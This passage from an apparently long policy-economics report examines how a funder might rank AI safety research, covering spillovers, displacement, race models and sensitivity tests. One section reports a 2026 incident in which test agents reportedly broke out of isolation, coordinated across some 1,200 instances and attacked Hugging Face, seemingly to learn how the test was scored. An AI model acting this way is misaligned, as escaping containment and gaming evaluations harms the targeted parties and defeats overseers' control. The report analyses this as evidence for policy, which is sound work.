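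The 2024 estimates for other countries are 5.64 per cent for Japan, 5.60 per cent for China, 4.24 per cent for South Korea and 4.09 per cent for Germany. China, South Korea and Germany allocate research less efficiently than Japan, but they lose less from their mistakes because they learn more from abroad. In the illustrative case, getting half of all knowledge from abroad reduces the value of correcting a given mistake by about four-fifths.

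### Adapting the model to AI safety

Patents would be a poor guide to AI safety research because much of it appears in papers, blog posts and shared code, and companies keep some of it secret. In 2025, Chen, Liu and Ma extended the innovation network to include scientific research, which would cover more of this work. But citations would still be a weak measure of use, because an engineer can copy a monitoring method without citing anyone, and a researcher may cite a paper only to disagree with it.

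Small errors in Ω can noticeably change the funding shares. Suppose interpretability researchers actually take 10 per cent of their knowledge from monitoring, perhaps because they use alarms in real products to choose which behaviour to study. The patient funder's share for interpretability then falls from 85 to 73 per cent. With no such link, that share would approach 100 per cent as the discount rate approached zero. Liu and Ma avoid that extreme by assuming that researchers in every field eventually learn something from every other field.

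Well-funded fields can also look more useful than they are, because they produce more papers for others to cite. Liu and Ma address this for the United States by rebuilding the network using only citations between Japanese patents, which American spending hardly affects. AI safety researchers around the world read the same papers, so there may be no separate group to use for a similar check. A funder could instead ask engineers which findings they used in the past year and whether they could have managed without them.

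The table of links may also become outdated quickly. Citation patterns between patent classes are almost identical ten years apart, and the correlation is still above 0.8 after three decades. But AI safety is too young to have a comparable record, and a new kind of AI system could change which fields matter to the others.

More seriously, the original model leaves out external harm. It bases the direct weights on each industry's share of the economy, so a field that protects the public without selling anything would have a weight close to zero. A safety funder needs to replace these weights with estimates of how much each field adds to total welfare, including the harm it prevents.

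Leaving out harm can also make a dangerous field rank too high. Liu and Ma find that the United States spends too little on the patent class that includes semiconductors, partly because many other fields build on it. If better chips also make dangerous AI systems easier to build, the case for spending more is weaker than their result suggests.

### Safety findings that raise capabilities

Other researchers can use safety findings to make AI systems more powerful. For example, interpretability might help developers find out why a system fails at long tasks and fix the problem. Training AI systems on people's feedback can make them refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes them better at following instructions and so easier to sell.

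The illustrative case can include this with a third field, capability research, which takes 10 per cent of its knowledge from interpretability and the rest from itself. The safety funder can't control how much others spend on it. Let c be the net harm from 1 per cent more capability knowledge, divided by the benefit of 1 per cent more knowledge in both safety fields.

| Net harm from capability research, c (illustrative) | Interpretability's share, patient funder | Interpretability's share, impatient funder |
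|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 per cent | 34 per cent |
| 1 | 72 per cent | 31 per cent |
| 1.5 | 50 per cent | 30 per cent |
| 2 | none | 28 per cent |

Interpretability does more harm than good for the patient funder once c exceeds about 1.8, and for the impatient funder once c exceeds 8. Patience increases the value of findings that other safety researchers build on, but also the harm from findings that capability researchers build on. If more capable AI is beneficial on balance, c is negative and interpretability should get more than 85 per cent of the patient funder's money.

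Safety research could also do harm by persuading a company to release a system it would otherwise have held back. Suppose a company will release a system only if the risk of disaster is below 1 per cent, and a safety method cuts that risk from 2 to 0.9 per cent. The method removes 1.1 percentage points of risk if the company would have released the system anyway, perhaps because it had underestimated the risk, but adds 0.9 points if the company would have waited. The method therefore reduces expected risk only if the chance of release without it was above 45 per cent.

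This concern is greatest when a system is either safe or disastrous, because partial progress may fix only the visible faults, which makes the system profitable and leaves the main danger in place. Partial progress has some value when each improvement makes a released system somewhat less harmful. Companies are less likely to do highly theoretical work themselves, so a grant for it is more likely to fund research that wouldn't otherwise be done, but the work might also supply the missing step that makes a dangerous system usable.

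But a safety method helps only if people use it. A method that cuts harm per use by 30 per cent but slows the system down might reach only 10 per cent of the market, lowering average harm per use by 3 per cent. A method that cuts harm per use by 15 per cent and improves the product might reach 60 per cent, lowering the average by 9 per cent. The second method reduces total harm more as long as it increases total use by less than about 6.6 per cent. A funder who rejected every method with commercial value would be left mainly with methods that few people would use.

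Both arguments seem right for some projects, and recent evidence does not show which case is more common. A single respondent raised the concern in O'Brien and colleagues' 2025 survey, and the size of the effect in Gan's 2026 model is an assumption. Neither study measures safety research's contribution to capability research.

A funder could start by comparing how often capability and safety papers and code build on past safety projects of the same kind. For a new project, it could ask both capability and safety researchers what they would do with a successful result. If the main use would be to train stronger systems, the funder could rank the project lower or support only the parts that help with monitoring. Keeping the results secret would reduce the danger but would also remove the knowledge spillovers that gave the project its high rank.

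### Why firms may pay for too little shared research

A company that funds research bears the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a testing method costs $50 million to develop and would save each of five AI developers $20 million in accident costs. Together they would save $100 million, but any one of them would lose $30 million by paying for the method alone, so each would rather wait for another to publish it.

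Patents do not fully solve this problem. A patent's owner can charge others for using the invention, but they can still learn from it and build something different. In Liu and Ma's simple market, firms do research only for the temporary profits from their patents, and they divide their spending according to the direct weights. In the illustrative case, they would give interpretability 20 per cent of the money, while the patient global funder would give it 85 per cent.

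Real companies seem to do better than this. Liu and Ma find that American industries with a higher ideal share of research receive more of it on average, although the remaining gaps account for the 8 per cent welfare loss. Large firms can use a discovery in several products, and others sell licences. The data exclude public research, so government funding alone doesn't explain the pattern. But these are established industries, and AI developers may have less reason to invest in findings that mainly help their rivals or the public.

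*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes two further pressures on AI companies. The race for market share may lead them to favour research that improves the next product. They also share a reputation, because one serious accident could turn the public and regulators against all of them. A company's care therefore protects its rivals' reputations as well as its own, and its rivals bear part of the damage if its carelessness causes an accident.

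Companies have good reasons to pay for safety research that improves their own products, such as training a chatbot not to insult customers. Only a few firms build large language models, and much of this research is specific to their systems, so they keep most of the benefit. Because companies might do this work without a grant, public money is likely to add more in research that applies to many kinds of AI or deals with dangers that have not yet affected sales.

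One possible remedy is a mutual insurer, which is owned by its customers. If it covered all five developers for the accidents in the example, it could save up to $100 million in claims by spending $50 million on the testing method. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends a specialised insurer for catastrophic accidents, ideally a mutual, and argues that governments would have to require companies to buy the cover. Its author works for an AI insurance company, though the company did not fund the research. An insurer has a reason to prevent only the losses it would have to pay for, so it would spend too little on preventing harm for which developers aren't liable, or losses far above its policy limits.

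## Allowing for how developers and governments respond

In most of the models so far, each firm is too small to affect prices or the common risk, so it has no reason to watch its rivals. But only a handful of companies build the most powerful AI systems, and they watch one another closely. Governments also react to these companies, especially after a visible failure. These responses can add to or cancel the direct effect of a grant, tax or rule.

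### Displacement

A company may stop paying for safety work once someone else funds it. Displacement is the share of funded work that others would have done anyway:

added work = funded work × (1 − displacement)

Suppose two grants cost the same. The first pays for 10 units of safety work, but companies would have done 80 per cent of it anyway, so it adds 2 units. The second pays for 4 units, of which companies would have done 10 per cent anyway, so it adds 3.6. The first grant adds more only if companies would have done less than 64 per cent of its work anyway.

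Displacement can vary with the size of a grant. In the earlier example from Tsoy's model, chatbot firms fully offset a rise in the provider's contribution from 40 to 70, so displacement is 100 per cent. If the funder instead raised the contribution from 40 to 130, the firms could offset only 60 of the extra 90, because 60 is all they were supplying, and displacement would fall to 67 per cent.

The company also keeps the money it saves. If a $10 million grant replaces $8 million of the company's own safety spending, and the company puts half of the savings into building more powerful systems, the grant adds $2 million to safety work and $4 million to capability research.

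Other funders respond too. If one charity pays for a popular project, another may move its money to the next project on its list. The first charity's grant then in effect pays for that next project, which may be much less valuable. Displacement can also be negative, meaning that a project leads others to spend more on safety. For example, a company may hire more safety staff because a shared testing tool makes them more productive.

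### Work that companies already have reason to do

According to an argument from September 2026, displacement is close to complete for much of AI safety. Accidents damage companies' reputations and lead to lawsuits and regulation, so companies spend on safety until another dollar there earns them as much as another dollar spent on capabilities. Outside money for the same work doesn't change where that point lies, so companies cut their own spending and the total hardly changes. On this view, funders should prefer work with little commercial value, such as theoretical research on much more capable systems, methods for verifying a treaty, and political advocacy.

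The argument holds when outside work is a close substitute for what companies do. If only half of a grant's findings overlap with a company's plans, displacement may be closer to 50 per cent than 100. People who care about extreme risks may also do the work differently from people whose job is to remove the most visible faults, a caveat already included in the argument.

Companies may also do much less safety work than a funder wants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that firms investing heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to faster rivals. A grant for work beyond what companies would choose to do displaces little, even if they already do some work of that kind. Technology companies may also reduce the effect of advocacy by lobbying more in response.

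### Do small failures make AI safer?

The second part of the argument is about warning signs, which are visible failures that society can recover from. Warning signs make companies and governments more aware of the risk, so they put more effort into safety. Failures then become rarer, awareness fades and effort falls again. A grant that prevents small failures could therefore weaken the pressure for regulation without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. The argument does not apply to AI systems that could already take over if nothing contained them, because safeguards are then essential.

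The main evidence is what happened after July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

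OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). The company was also assessing whether its next model had dangerous hacking abilities, so the attack may not be the only reason for the delay. These actions show that OpenAI changed its behaviour, but not whether it changed its safety spending, and no company appears to have published comparable spending figures from before and after the attack.

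The political response was more limited. Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (September 2026) that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation. Later that month, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord requires safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development.

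| Claim | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Visible failures make companies more careful | OpenAI's pause after the attack | Spending figures, and whether the caution lasts |
| Visible failures lead to regulation | A Senate investigation and a voluntary accord | A binding rule that clearly resulted from a failure |
| Fewer failures make companies and governments careless | None from this case | A long enough period with few failures |

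Even the first claim is open to dispute. In the race model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), warning shots do not stop developers from accelerating. A developer that believes it is safer than its rivals can also treat their failures as a reason to get ahead of them.

A more basic objection is that small failures harm people. Suppose a project would prevent an incident that would cost outsiders $1 billion. The incident would also raise the chance of an effective rule by 1 percentage point, and the rule would prevent $50 billion of later harm. The lost warning is worth $0.5 billion, so the project has a net value of $0.5 billion. Preventing the incident would be a mistake only if the incident raised the chance of the rule by more than 2 points. One attack and three months of reactions are far too little evidence to estimate that increase.

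The calculation also assumes that the incident stays small and that a frightened government passes a good rule. A funder can often avoid the trade-off by paying for tools that both stop failures and report them publicly. The input sheet should therefore separately record how many failures an option prevents and how many it reveals.

### When dearer computing makes AI safer

A tax on computing also has different effects when developers are racing. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy computing capacity and divide it between performance and safety:

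performance = B × (computing for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each task, and α and β measure how quickly the results grow as it uses more computing. The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Safety is the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster, so a value of 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one.

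Each developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of total performance. The winner receives a prize if there is no disaster, and every developer suffers a loss if there is one. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause the disaster. In the other version, only the winner can.

For identical developers, a higher price of computing makes a disaster less likely if and only if:

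θ > α / β

To see why, suppose a lower price leads a developer to double its computing for both purposes. This multiplies its safety odds by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold for θ is 1. Starting from odds of 9, or a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, the odds fall to about 7.6 (88 per cent) if θ is 1.5 and rise to about 10.7 (91 per cent) if θ is 0.5. Developers could also change how they divide the computing, but Jensen and colleagues find the same threshold when they solve for each developer's best choice. One sentence in their introduction reverses the condition, but their derivation supports the version here.

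A capacity charge that helps when firms take prices as given could therefore make a race more dangerous. The paper offers little evidence on which side of the threshold AI lies. It cites many experiments on how performance grows with computing but far fewer on safety. For self-driving cars, θ may be low or even negative, because few people would buy a fast car that crashes. For systems that might deceive their developers, θ could be high. Until someone measures θ, a ranking should allow for the possibility that a computing tax could either improve or reduce safety.

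### Which developer to subsidise

A funder could instead offer cheap computing to one developer. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising the more careful developer can backfire, because its rival may cut corners to keep up and the careful developer may be unable to offset the extra danger. Subsidising the less careful developer gives it a lead, which reduces the pressure to rush, and its careful rival is less willing to cut corners in response.

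| How the developers differ | Safer one to subsidise | When this holds |
|---|---|---|
| One is better at improving performance | The better one | θ is high, or only the winner can cause a disaster and θ is above −1 |
| One is better at improving performance | The other one | Any developer can cause a disaster and θ is low |
| One believes safety is much harder to achieve | The one who believes it is harder | Only the winner can cause a disaster, and their beliefs differ enough |
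| One expects a disaster to cost it more | Often the one who expects a lower cost | Depends on several other values |

Subsidizing the safer recipient may still be worse than subsidizing no one. In one of the paper's examples, where θ is high and one developer is twice as productive as the other, halving the price for the more productive developer is safer than halving it for the other, but giving no subsidy is safest.

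A small subsidy may raise the risk, while a large enough one can make disaster extremely unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer has time for safety. This holds only if the size of the prize is fixed. A developer that wanted more powerful AI for its own sake might use the cheap computing to improve performance even without rivals. A funder would also have to subtract what customers lose when one company dominates the market.

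Jensen and colleagues solved the model on a computer for many combinations of values, so these results are regular patterns rather than proofs. Developers in the model also make a single choice and cannot enter or leave the race.

### How the number of developers matters

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. The resources a firm puts into speed improve its chance of being first but leave less for safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

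When there are more than a critical number of firms, they race to build AGI even though each expects to lose more from it than it gains. Suppose the winner gains $100 billion if there is no catastrophe, a catastrophe costs every firm $200 billion, and the risk of catastrophe is 40 per cent whoever wins. Winning is then worth −$20 billion on average (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200), and losing is worth −$80 billion (−0.4 × 200). Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if someone is going to build it, each firm would rather win the race.

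The same critical number of firms determines whether limits on computing help. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but it lowers the risk of catastrophe when there are few firms and raises it when there are many. A limit on computing can therefore raise that risk in a concentrated market (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026). Mergers can make the race safer. A public AI project that puts safety before speed can too, because private rivals may become more cautious in response.

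Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can gain by credibly committing to go slowly, since its rivals should slow down too. But in Gan's model of three competing laboratories, when one slows down, the other two only partly match it, and the risk falls much less than it would under a rule that binds all three.

Gan compares two such rules for the period in which AI progresses from automating software research to surpassing the best human experts in every field. Laboratories that race get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. If each must devote 25 per cent of its computing to safety, the risk falls to 53.6 per cent. If a common rule on research instead lengthens the period to 69 months, the risk falls to 4.1 per cent. A funder who looked only at the amount of safety research would miss most of this difference.

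These figures describe a scenario, and the starting risk comes from another group's judgement. Gan repeats the analysis with a starting risk of 25 per cent. He separates two reasons for racing: the prize for being first, and the fact that each laboratory bears only part of the danger it creates. Each reason's share of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule depends on which one he removes first, so he averages over both orders. The prize accounts for 65 per cent of the gap when the starting risk is 75 per cent, but only 44 per cent when it is 25 per cent. Making developers pay for the danger they cause would therefore look relatively more useful at the lower starting risk.

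In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, they would all slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead. Real laboratories publish late and keep some findings secret, and publication helps foreign rivals, so a funder should not expect the full benefit from an open-source policy.

### When developers can watch one another

Rivals may sometimes restrain themselves without any rule. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that see each other's progress and can speed up or pause at any time. A disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm moves ahead of what safety research can handle. If the yearly risk beyond that point is constant, both firms are better off keeping pace with safety than racing when:

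yearly risk ≥ (1 − g) × profit growth

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' maximum speed, and profit growth is the yearly rise in each firm's profit when both race. If profit growth is 4 per cent and g is 0.5, the threshold is a risk of 2 per cent a year. A research programme that raised g to 0.8 would lower the threshold to 0.8 per cent.

Two firms may race even when both would be better off showing restraint. They race when risk is low, and racing is no longer stable when risk is high. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can sustain itself, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Faster safety research makes restraint easier but is never enough on its own to rule out a race. Restraint is harder when firms can hide their capabilities, because one can build a lead before its rival notices.

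Tools for revealing what developers have built may therefore have value beyond the faults they find. But a tool that speeds up detection only somewhat could make matters worse. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms that stop cannot start again, and each is unsure whether its rival would ever stop. With little trust, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, both might stop immediately, but somewhat faster detection tempts each to wait for the other to stop first. Still faster detection makes stopping immediately stable again. Before ranking such a tool highly, a funder should check whether its money can speed up detection enough to get past the harmful range.

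### How responses change a ranking

The table applies these responses to four invented options that cost the same. Figures are in millions of dollars of expected harm prevented. The last step adds or subtracts the effect of rivals' behaviour and of lost warning signs.

| Option (illustrative) | If nobody responds | Displacement | After displacement | Other responses | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
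| Research on safer chatbots | 100 | 80 per cent | 20 | −5 (fewer warning signs) | 15 |
| Cheap computing for a careful developer | 60 | 30 per cent | 42 | −30 (rival cuts corners) | 12 |
| Theoretical safety research | 40 | 10 per cent | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| System for verifying developers' progress | 30 | 0 per cent | 30 | +20 (rivals slow down) | 50 |

The verification system moves from last place to first, and chatbot research falls from first to third. Displacement accounts for most of the drop in chatbot research's total. Leaving out the uncertain effect of warning signs would raise that total only to 20 and wouldn't change the order. Chatbot research would return to first place if displacement were below 45 per cent, so that estimate deserves more of the funder's time.

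### Estimating displacement

Before announcing a grant, a funder can ask companies for their research plans and budgets. Plans with dates and named staff are better evidence than a general statement of interest. Companies that hope for a subsidy have a reason to understate what they would do without one, so the funder should also ask engineers elsewhere and check job advertisements and recent publications.

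A grant may also only bring forward work that would have happened later. If a method would be useful for five years and a company would have developed it one year later without the grant, the grant adds one year of benefit out of five. Displacement is then 80 per cent, even if nobody was working on the method when the funder made the grant.

A lottery can give funders firmer evidence about displacement for future rounds. Suppose a funder has 20 equally promising proposals, chooses 10 at random and finds a year later that nine of the funded projects and six of the 10 unfunded ones are complete. About six of the nine would have gone ahead anyway, so displacement is about 67 per cent. With such a small sample, the true figure could be lower or higher. The unfunded teams may also have taken money from other safety work, so the funder should ask who paid them and what those backers would otherwise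 have funded.

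## Testing whether the ranking survives a change of model

A more detailed model doesn't always change the order of the options. Adding other countries to the potato study cut every option's net benefit but left the order the same, while letting all prices adjust turned one of Pinter's capacity charges from mildly helpful to harmful. Before paying for a larger model, a funder can check which kind of case it faces by adding the missing effects to a simple calculation, one at a time, and noting which ones change the order.

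### One comparison under five sets of assumptions

In a hypothetical market, customers spend $100 billion a year on AI services. Providers can supply any amount at the same unit cost, and competition keeps the price equal to that cost. A funder can pay for one of two research projects that cost the same. The first would develop audits that cut external harm per unit of use by 30 per cent but raise unit cost by 1 per cent. The second would develop a reliability method that cuts harm per unit by 10 per cent and unit cost by 5 per cent. Either project would succeed if funded, and every provider would use the result.

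Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it. Figures are annual net benefits in billions of dollars, before subtracting the equal research costs.

| What the calculation includes (illustrative) | Audits | Reliability method |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus only | −1.0 | 5.1 |
| $10 billion of existing external harm | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| $30 billion of existing harm, once other sectors and countries count | 8.2 | 6.8 |
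| A quarter of audited use moves to places that don't require audits | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| Demand elasticity of 3 instead of 1, once linked sectors adjust | 6.5 | 4.3 |

The top-ranked option changes three times. A funder would choose the reliability method if they stopped at the second or fourth row, and audits if they stopped at the third or fifth.

For the first row, demand is a straight line with an elasticity of 1 at the starting price, so audits reduce use by 1 per cent and the reliability method raises it by 5 per cent. With audits, customers pay $0.99 billion more for the use that remains and lose $0.005 billion of surplus on the use they give up. The reliability method saves them $5 billion on existing use and gives them $0.125 billion of surplus on the extra use.

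Audits cut harm to 0.7 × 0.99 = 0.693 of its original level, a fall of 30.7 per cent. The reliability method cuts it to 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945, a fall of 5.5 per cent. If existing harm is $10 billion, these reductions are worth $3.07 billion and $0.55 billion. If it is $30 billion, they are worth $9.21 billion and $1.65 billion, which is enough to put audits ahead.

In the fourth row, some customers switch to providers in countries without the audit requirement. Their use keeps its old harm rate, and switching costs them as much as the audit would have, so total use and surplus stay the same. Average harm per unit is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.775 of its old level. Total harm falls by $6.98 billion (30 × (1 − 0.775 × 0.99)), and subtracting the $0.995 billion loss of surplus leaves $6.0 billion. The figure for the reliability method stays the same because that method makes the service cheaper,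 which gives customers no reason to switch to providers abroad.

In the last row, other industries can reorganise. Firms may rebuild their products around AI services if these become cheaper, or go back to hiring people if they become more expensive. With an elasticity of 3, the reliability method raises use by 15 per cent and harm by 3.5 per cent (0.9 × 1.15 = 1.035), or $1.05 billion. Subtracting this from the surplus gain of $5.375 billion leaves $4.3 billion. Audits reduce use by 3 per cent, harm by $7.45 billion and surplus by $0.985 billion.

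Thurman's result implies that, because unit costs are constant, the area behind the equilibrium demand curve already includes gains and losses in the linked markets. The example assumes that those markets cause no further change in external harm. It also assumes that their adjustment makes demand more responsive. That assumption fails if customers who leave AI services push up the price of the alternatives, because fewer will then follow them. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same relocation, the reliability method would rank first, with $7.4 billion compared with $5.9 billion.

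### Finding the ties

The exact benefits matter less to the funder than the values at which the two options tie. With $30 billion of existing harm, the tie comes at:

share of use that relocates = 0.16η / (1 − 0.01η)

Here η is the elasticity of demand. Audits lead if less use relocates than this, and the reliability method leads if more does.

| Elasticity of demand (illustrative) | Relocation at which the options tie |
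|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 per cent |
| 1 | 16 per cent |
| 2 | 33 per cent |
| 3 | 49 per cent |

The formula can also be solved for the elasticity that produces a tie, which is about 1.5 when a quarter of use relocates. In that case, the funder only needs to know whether the elasticity is above or below 1.5.

Existing harm also has a tie value. With an elasticity of 1 and no relocation, it is about $24 billion a year, and audits lead above it. Across relocation rates from zero to 25 per cent and elasticities from 1 to 3, the reliability method always leads when harm is below about $18 billion a year, and audits always lead when it is above about $34 billion. Between those figures, the order depends on relocation and elasticity.

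The analyst should also test the assumptions behind the ties. If relocated use became twice as harmful, perhaps because foreign regulators are weaker, the tie at an elasticity of 1 would drop from 16 to about 4 per cent, so the analyst should check this assumption carefully. Two other assumptions hardly matter. If switching provider cost customers nothing, audits would be worth $6.2 billion instead of $6.0 billion in the fourth row, still less than the reliability method. If the demand curve were bent instead of straight, with an elasticity of 1 at every point, the tie would move only from 16 to 17 per cent.

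Displacement could easily matter more than any of this, because companies already have good reason to cut their own costs. In the fourth row, the reliability method loses its lead if companies would have done 12 per cent of the reliability work anyway and none of the audit work.

### Testing effects together

Adding effects in sequence shows how each one works, but it can mislead a funder about which ones matter. Relocation reversed the ranking in the table because the analyst added it before changing the elasticity. If the analyst had changed the elasticity first, audits would have led by $8.6 billion to $4.3 billion, and relocation would then have narrowed the lead without reversing it.

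A worse flaw of changing one value at a time from the simplest case is that it can miss the effect of changing several together. The simplest case has $10 billion of harm, no relocation and an elasticity of 1. Raising only relocation to 25 per cent, or only the elasticity to 3, leaves the order unchanged, so an analyst might conclude that neither matters. The next table gives the leader and the size of its lead for every combination.

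| Relocation and elasticity (illustrative) | $10 billion of existing harm | $30 billion of existing harm |
|---|---|---|
| None, 1 | Reliability method by $3.6 billion | Audits by $1.4 billion |
| 25 per cent, 1 | Reliability method by $4.3 billion | Reliability method by $0.8 billion |
| None, 3 | Reliability method by $2.8 billion | Audits by $4.3 billion |
| 25 per cent, 3 | Reliability method by $3.5 billion | Audits by $2.1 billion |

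With more harm at stake, relocation matters when the elasticity is 1 but not when it is 3. The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025), which guides officials who assess proposed EU laws, warns that one-at-a-time tests are common because they need fewer resources, but can be inaccurate or insufficient. The alternative is to give each uncertain input a probability distribution, then repeatedly draw a value from each distribution and run the model. This captures effects like this one, which appear only when inputs change together.

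The analyst can run a model this small thousands of times in a spreadsheet. Large models may take too long, so the European Commission suggests building an emulator, a simpler formula that approximates the large model's results. The distributions are harder to obtain because they rely on experiments, physical limits and expert opinion, and collecting this evidence may take significant resources.

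### Screening before modelling

Most options have too many side effects to model them all, so the funder should first estimate roughly how large each side effect could plausibly be and compare that with the gap between the options. In the third row of the first table, audits lead by $1.44 billion. An effect worth $20 million, such as the wage correction for the rule on human reviewers, can't change that order by itself.

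To screen a linked market, the analyst multiplies three numbers: how much the option changes use, the share of that change that moves to or from the linked market, and the external harm per dollar spent there. Audits reduce use by 1 per cent, or $1 billion. If 60 per cent of that goes to a rival service, the rival would have to cause $2.40 of harm per dollar to cancel the lead. AI services in the example cause 30 cents of harm per dollar, so the funder can leave the rival out unless it is about eight times as harmful per dollar.

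The same calculation shows which markets need attention. Size matters because even a small percentage change in a large sector involves a lot of money. Strong links carry more of the effect into other sectors, and when external harm is high, the usual argument for ignoring linked markets does not hold. The analyst can often set aside a market with only one of these features until later. Several small effects may still add up, so the analyst should list everything left out and compare the total with the gap.

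After screening, the funder can work through the remaining effects in a fixed order:

1. Calculate surplus and external harm in the option's own market.
2. Add the largest remaining spillover and record any change in the order, then do the same for the next.
3. Find the value of each uncertain number at which the leading options tie, and test combinations of those numbers.
4. Spend the research budget on the numbers most likely to change the decision.
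5. Publish the order where it holds throughout the plausible range, and group the options where it doesn't.

An option that ranks last in every plausible case needs no further modelling, even if its benefits are very uncertain. As with the discount rate, the funder should choose the plausible ranges before seeing the results.

### Official advice on choosing a model

Governments face the same choice when they assess regulations. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives its analysts detailed advice on partial equilibrium, general equilibrium and the simpler compliance-cost estimate in *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses* (EPA, 2024). This estimate adds up what regulated firms spend to obey a rule, assuming that they produce the same amount as before.

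EPA's earlier guidance based the choice of model mainly on how many sectors a policy would affect. The current version puts more emphasis on why other sectors matter. A general-equilibrium model is most likely to add value when prices in one market strongly affect demand in others and those other markets already have significant distortions, such as taxes, market power or regulations. Without distortions, effects in linked markets matter little for total welfare, as in the coffee and tea example.

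Under the European Commission's principle of proportionality, the depth of an analysis should match the likely size of the impacts. Officials first screen for the economic, social and environmental effects that matter most to the decision. They then consider the available data, expertise, money and time, and whether anyone has used the method before. The Commission's toolbox describes general-equilibrium models as a typical way to measure indirect effects, but sets no threshold for using one.

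| Question | European Commission | EPA |
|---|---|---|
| Where should the analyst start? | Screen for the most significant impacts | Estimate direct compliance costs |
| When does general equilibrium help? | When indirect effects matter and the effort is proportionate | When links between prices and existing distortions are both significant |
| How complex should the model be? | In proportion to the size and importance of the impacts | "No more complicated than necessary" |
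| How should the analyst treat uncertainty? | Test whether it changes the ranking of options | Test important assumptions and justify the choice of model |

A safety funder could use both sets of questions, the Commission's to decide how much to spend and EPA's to decide what kind of model to buy. EPA also advises analysts to concentrate on costs that strongly affect net benefits and the ranking of the options, which supports looking for ties before adding detail.

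Official advice conflicts on input-output models, which use fixed ratios to trace how a change in one industry's output affects its suppliers. For initiatives that affect several markets, a decision tree from DJSIR, the jobs and industry department of the Australian state of Victoria, recommends a general-equilibrium model if the initiative is large enough to justify the expense and an input-output model if it is smaller. EPA tells analysts not to use input-output models to estimate social cost, because these models assume that prices stay fixed and firms can't switch inputs.

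EPA's advice is better for ranking safety options. In an input-output model, a rule that forced firms to hire thousands of reviewers could appear to increase economic activity, even though those people would otherwise have done other useful work. When a full model is too expensive, a funder should use a small multi-market model with prices that adjust.

A safety funder would also have to go beyond both sets of advice when accounting for harm. EPA says that a general-equilibrium model's measure of welfare is incomplete if the model leaves out environmental harm. Farrow and Rose (2018), in *Welfare Analysis*, explain that the theory behind these models has moved closer to standard microeconomics, but their 2016 working paper describes models that include environmental externalities as the exception. An EPA white paper on economy-wide models covers only costs and leaves benefits to a companion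 paper to keep each discussion manageable, but it warns that the two may depend on each other. They do in the example, where the 15 per cent rise in use that adds to the reliability method's surplus also wipes out its reduction in harm. Both estimates therefore have to use the same elasticity.

### What a larger model could add

The EPA Science Advisory Board's *SAB Advice on the Use of Economy-Wide Models* (2017) identifies several advantages of using general-equilibrium models for air pollution rules, including that they can show how a new rule interacts with existing taxes.

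The effect on taxes could change the comparison between audits and the reliability method. When prices rise, wages buy less, and some people work fewer hours. Income tax already discourages work, so society loses more than it would from the price rise alone. EPA treats this as one of the main reasons to use a general-equilibrium model. Audits raise prices and the reliability method lowers them, so including the effect would favour the reliability method.

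In the last row of the first table, audits lead by $2.14 billion, and the two options' surplus effects differ by $6.36 billion. To produce a tie, the tax effect would have to make every gain or loss of surplus about a third larger (2.14 / 6.36 = 0.34). A funder could ask a tax economist whether an effect that large is plausible before building a model of it.

Other evidence shows that spillovers can be large. Ivanova, Kancs and Thissen (2019), in *EU Economic Modelling System*, estimate the effects of the European Institute of Innovation and Technology, which had a proposed budget of €3 billion for 2021 to 2027. Their general-equilibrium model divides the EU into 276 regions, each with 63 industries, and links them through trade, migration and shared knowledge. In the model, spillovers across the EU are much larger than the direct effects, and their share grows over time. Some unfunded regions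 lose output because funded regions take their customers and businesses.

A funder who looked only at the supported regions would miss most of the total effect and all of the regions that lost. But the study measures economic output, and its results depend on how easily knowledge and businesses move in the model. Ivanova and colleagues estimated the main research and education parameters from data rather than assuming them, which makes the results more credible.

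Even the direction of the correction can vary. *Exploring the General Equilibrium Costs of Sector-Specific Environmental Regulations* (2019) finds that engineering estimates understate the social cost of pollution rules, by an amount that depends on the regulated sector and on what firms buy to reduce pollution. The European Commission cites an assessment of EU clean-air policy in which direct costs could exceed the loss of GDP, because industries that supply cleaner technology expand. The two results are compatible because GDP and social cost measure different things, but together they rule out a standard percentage correction.

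### What a larger model could get wrong

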